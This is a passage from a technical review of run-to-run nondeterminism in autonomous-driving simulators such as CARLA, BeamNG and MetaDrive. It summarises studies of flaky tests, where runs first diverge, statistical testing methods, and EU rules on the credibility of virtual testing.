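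2. Simulator settings: fix the time step, random seeds, navigation mesh and software versions.
3. External settings: test the memory, control the simulator's priority, and run load-generating programs to see how busy the computer can get before positions vary.
4. Execution: repeat each test, increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time, and log the actors' positions and the load.
5. Analysis: calculate max σ for each experiment and identify which causes need a limit.

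A tester who completes all five stages can claim only that, on the computer and simulator version tested, the tested actors repeat their paths to within 1 cm, provided the load stays below a stated level and the run ends at the first collision. The claim relies on max σ, which can hide rare large errors. It applies to the simulator, not the driving software.

### From centimetres to verdicts

A developer or regulator wants to know whether the car hit a cyclist, and the Bristol deviations in centimetres don't answer that.

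Suppose a simulated car overtakes a cyclist with an average gap of 4 cm, and its sideways position follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the car touches the cyclist in about 3 runs in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 3 cm, which the Bristol team found for two cars on a heavily loaded computer, it touches the cyclist in about 9% of runs. If the average gap is 1 m, contact is extremely unlikely with either deviation.

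Driving software can turn an even smaller difference into a different outcome, because it makes yes-or-no decisions. For example, software might turn left across traffic only if the next oncoming car is at least 4 seconds away. At 10 m/s, a car 40.00 m away leaves exactly 4 seconds, so the software turns. In the next run the same car is 39.99 m away, so the software waits. If the turn takes longer than the software predicted, the first run ends in a collision and the second doesn't. The runs differed by only 1 cm at the moment of decision, so a simulator can meet the Bristol tolerance and still produce a collision in one run but not the other.

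Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, report a case from CARLA in which a simulated car approaches a bicycle from behind. The car avoids the bicycle in one run and hits it in a repeat of the same test.

### Tests with driving software in control

Amini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flakiness. Hard flakiness, the ordinary kind, is when a test's verdict changes between runs. Soft flakiness is variation in the score behind the verdict, such as the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle. They measure soft flakiness as the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so a single outlying run can make it large.

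They ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five setups, two of which used another driving simulator, BeamNG. They ran both simulators in synchronous mode and fixed the random seeds they could control. The table gives the hard flaky rate for the least stable requirement in each setup.

| Simulator | Driving software | Tests | Hard flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% |
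| CARLA | Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows share a simulator and a driver, so the difference between 74% and 1% comes from the tests. An empty single-lane road gives the car little to react to. Soft flakiness was more common, affecting between 4% and 98% of tests depending on the setup and the requirement. (The paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 68%, but its detailed counts support 98%.)

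Throwing out runs that look wrong would not solve the problem. Two of the authors watched videos of 40 flaky tests. In one, the streets disappeared, breaking the laws of physics, and in 11 a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning round. They classed the variations in the other 28 as normal driving.

Running each test once also misses failures. The researchers ran 1,000 tests once each with Pylot and found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they found 66.

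In their 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues used an established benchmark instead of random tests. They divided its long routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each one ten times in CARLA 0.9.10.1, with the neural network TransFuser++ driving. The number of safety violations varied between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). In MetaDrive, a simpler open-source simulator, it did not vary in any of 200 scenarios.

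In one CARLA scenario, the test car meets a red car at a four-way junction. In one run it gets through safely, and in another it hits the red car. In a third, the two cars block each other. In a fourth, they block each other until the test car tries to push through and hits both the red car and a motorcyclist. The authors suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to these different outcomes.

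This version of CARLA predates the deterministic option for background traffic, so random traffic may have contributed to the 31%. The rate was higher in the 2026 follow-up, although it used version 0.9.15, which has the option. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one hazard, and the results changed in 96 (44%). In MetaDrive, the results changed in 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

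The least stable checks in CARLA were keeping up with surrounding traffic and avoiding collisions with other vehicles. Across the 96 flaky scenarios, the standard deviation of the number of violations averaged 0.47 for the first and 0.32 for the second. It was below 0.1 for every other check, including collisions with pedestrians.

The researchers counted any change in the number of violations, so the 31% and 44% don't measure how often a pass turns into a failure. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky although it fails every time. The count can also change when the car's behaviour doesn't. In the most variable scenario of 2025, the car drove through a street barrier in the same way on every run, but CARLA's collision sensor reported anything from zero to five collisions. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection, which the researchers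 think may explain some of the instability in the collision check.

On the other hand, ten runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing a result that occurs in 1% of runs.

The gap between CARLA and MetaDrive is also hard to interpret. The researchers used different driving software and scenarios in each, and MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians, cyclists or stop signs. Osikowicz and colleagues did not intend the figures as a comparison of the two simulators.

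### Where the runs begin to differ

For the 2026 study, Osikowicz and colleagues also looked for the moment at which two runs of a scenario first differed. They recorded each run as a sequence that alternates between observations, which contain everything the car's sensors report at that step, and the actions the software takes in response. Each sequence starts with an observation, so observations are in odd positions and actions are in even positions.

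If two runs first differ at an observation, the simulator supplied different data even though the software had done the same thing in both. If they first differ at an action, the software responded differently to identical data. The paper states this general rule the wrong way round, with observations at even positions, but it treats the individual cases correctly, so the error doesn't affect the main result.

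All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged. In 217 of them, the first difference came at position 1, 3 or 5, within the first three observations, or about 0.15 s of simulated time. So little has happened by then that the likely cause is how the simulator loads the world and places the vehicles. The other three diverged at positions 18, 19 and 23, after at least nine identical observations, so CARLA can keep two runs identical for a while if they start identically.

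This fits CARLA's instruction to reload the world before each repetition. MetaDrive also failed to initialise properly when the researchers ran several scenarios in sequence during the 2025 study, and they fixed this by resetting it before each one.

The method compares elements by cosine similarity, which checks whether two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and ignores how large the numbers are. Half throttle and full throttle therefore count as identical if the car is neither braking nor steering. The method could miss such a difference in the software's action, detect its effect in the next observation, and wrongly identify the simulator as the source. This can't happen at position 1, because the software hasn't acted yet.

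The researchers also calculated an overall similarity score for CARLA, and the score fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. Each pair of elements gets a similarity between 0 and 1, and the score is the running product of these values. At 20 steps per second, 12 seconds contain 240 observations and 240 actions. If each of these 480 pairs is 99.5% similar, the score is 0.995⁴⁸⁰, or about 9%. A low score can therefore come from many tiny differences between runs, and it doesn't measure how far apart the cars were.

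The tracing method detects even tiny differences in sensor data and doesn't measure positions, so the early divergence is consistent with the Bristol finding that, at moderate load, positions stayed within 1 cm until a collision.

Driving software can still amplify an early difference between runs. Stopping at the first collision, as the Bristol team suggests, does not prevent this, because the difference may determine whether the collision happens. Logging sensor data and positions in the same runs could show how differences in sensor data lead to differences in position.

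### Whether the variation is unavoidable

Osikowicz and colleagues cite the Bristol study in both of their papers as confirming that some nondeterminism is unavoidable in simulators built on game engines. The Bristol abstract gives this reading some support, since it calls game engines "seldom deterministic" and refers to CARLA's "inherent shortcomings".

The Bristol team showed that CARLA 0.9.6 varied between runs even with a fixed time step and synchronous mode. They tested only one simulator on one engine, and the experiment doesn't show that such variation is unavoidable. Scenarios with only pedestrians were repeatable at every load, and the scenarios with cars met the tolerance under the two restrictions. Chance and colleagues also propose a fully deterministic simulator as future work, which would make little sense if they considered variation unavoidable in principle.

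The 2026 tracing results also count against the stronger reading. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that CARLA could support much more reproducible tests if its developers dealt with the variation at start-up.

### What testers can do about it

One response is to control the simulator better by applying the settings and limits from the Bristol work and giving every run a clean start. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend using the latest release and running the short determinism tests that come with CARLA before the main experiment. They warn that passing those tests doesn't guarantee repeatability in every scenario.

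Testers may be unable to remove some variation between runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even with the same seed. The Bristol results don't contradict this, because the pedestrians in the Bristol tests followed fixed routes.

Another option is a simulator designed to be deterministic. The Bristol paper mentions rFpro, a commercial driving simulator, and notes that its full determinism is the vendor's claim. Billington (2018), in *New AV simulation engine ensures deterministic results*, reported a similar claim from AImotive, which built its own engine for aiSim2 instead of using a game engine. The company said aiSim2 draws every frame the same way each time, but Billington's report includes no measurements. AImotive's chief scientist also said that game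 engines were not accurate enough for automotive simulation, which is a separate matter from repeatability. A buyer can check the repeatability claim by running the five-stage procedure on the product with their own scenarios.

If the variation can't be removed, testers can repeat each test and report the results as statistics. As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking at least 30 scenarios with at least 10 runs each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. This is enough to find out whether a simulator has a problem, but ten runs are weak evidence that a particular scenario is safe. If a car avoids a collision in all ten, the true collision rate in that simulated scenario could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a collision.

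Repeating every test takes a lot of computing time, so Amini and colleagues trained machine-learning classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers scored between 82% and 96% in three setups, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A team could then repeat only the tests predicted to be flaky. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination of simulator and driving software, because they didn't expect a classifier trained on one combination to work on another.

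In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) include statistical uncertainty in the test result. In one of their CARLA scenarios, they narrow the gap between two parked cars in 12 steps until it closes. They run each width with three traffic seeds and estimate how likely the driving software is to attempt the gap and how likely it is to get through without contact. They report the width at which each probability crosses one half, with an uncertainty range. Where the outcomes are mixed, they calculate this range by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs. They treat every run as a separate random trial because, in their tests, a fixed seed did not reproduce a run.

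Testing across a range of conditions suits an unrepeatable simulator better than a single pass-or-fail verdict, because results near the boundary between passing and failing will change from run to run. In the narrowing-gap test, one driving system reliably stopped once the gap was too small, while another always drove on and hit the parked cars, a difference that run-to-run variation would not obscure.

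Foster and colleagues test relationships instead of single outcomes. For example, they require that the model of the car not affect how many violations the driving software commits. They draw a diagram of which factors can influence which others, use it to correct for misleading correlations, and estimate the effect with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the car model makes a difference. The method can reuse data from earlier runs, which saves time because their scenarios averaged about 13 minutes each.

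Debugging can also be statistical. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of a failing test until only those needed to cause the failure remain. The standard method runs each shortened test once, so a flaky result can make it keep or remove the wrong parts. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* describes a version that repeats the runs and compares the failures statistically. In experiments with a lift-control system and a mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. This partly answers the Bristol team's worry that bugs are hard to fix without a deterministic simulator.

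Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use several simulators and focus on the tests that fail in all of them. On average, 70% of the failures they found this way were valid, which they define as occurring in all three of their simulators, compared with 47% when they searched with one simulator. They tested only lane keeping. Safety evidence that relies on agreement may also miss a real failure that appears in only one simulator because the others model the relevant physics badly.

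These statistics are not accident rates for real roads. If a car hits a cyclist in 10% of identical simulated runs, the 10% reflects things like thread timing and start-up differences, while real traffic varies for other reasons. Developers can still learn from the result that the car has almost no margin in that situation. They would miss this if they averaged the runs into a single score or discarded the test as flaky.

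### Approval rules

European rules require manufacturers to document why an approval authority should trust their simulations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and Part 4 of its Annex III covers the credibility of the virtual tools used to validate them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left that part unchanged. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help a human driver who remains responsible for the car, has a matching annex. For automated driving, *ADS* (2024), a draft published through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), proposed turning earlier safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. A record of how much positions and verdicts change between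 identical runs would be useful evidence in any of these assessments.
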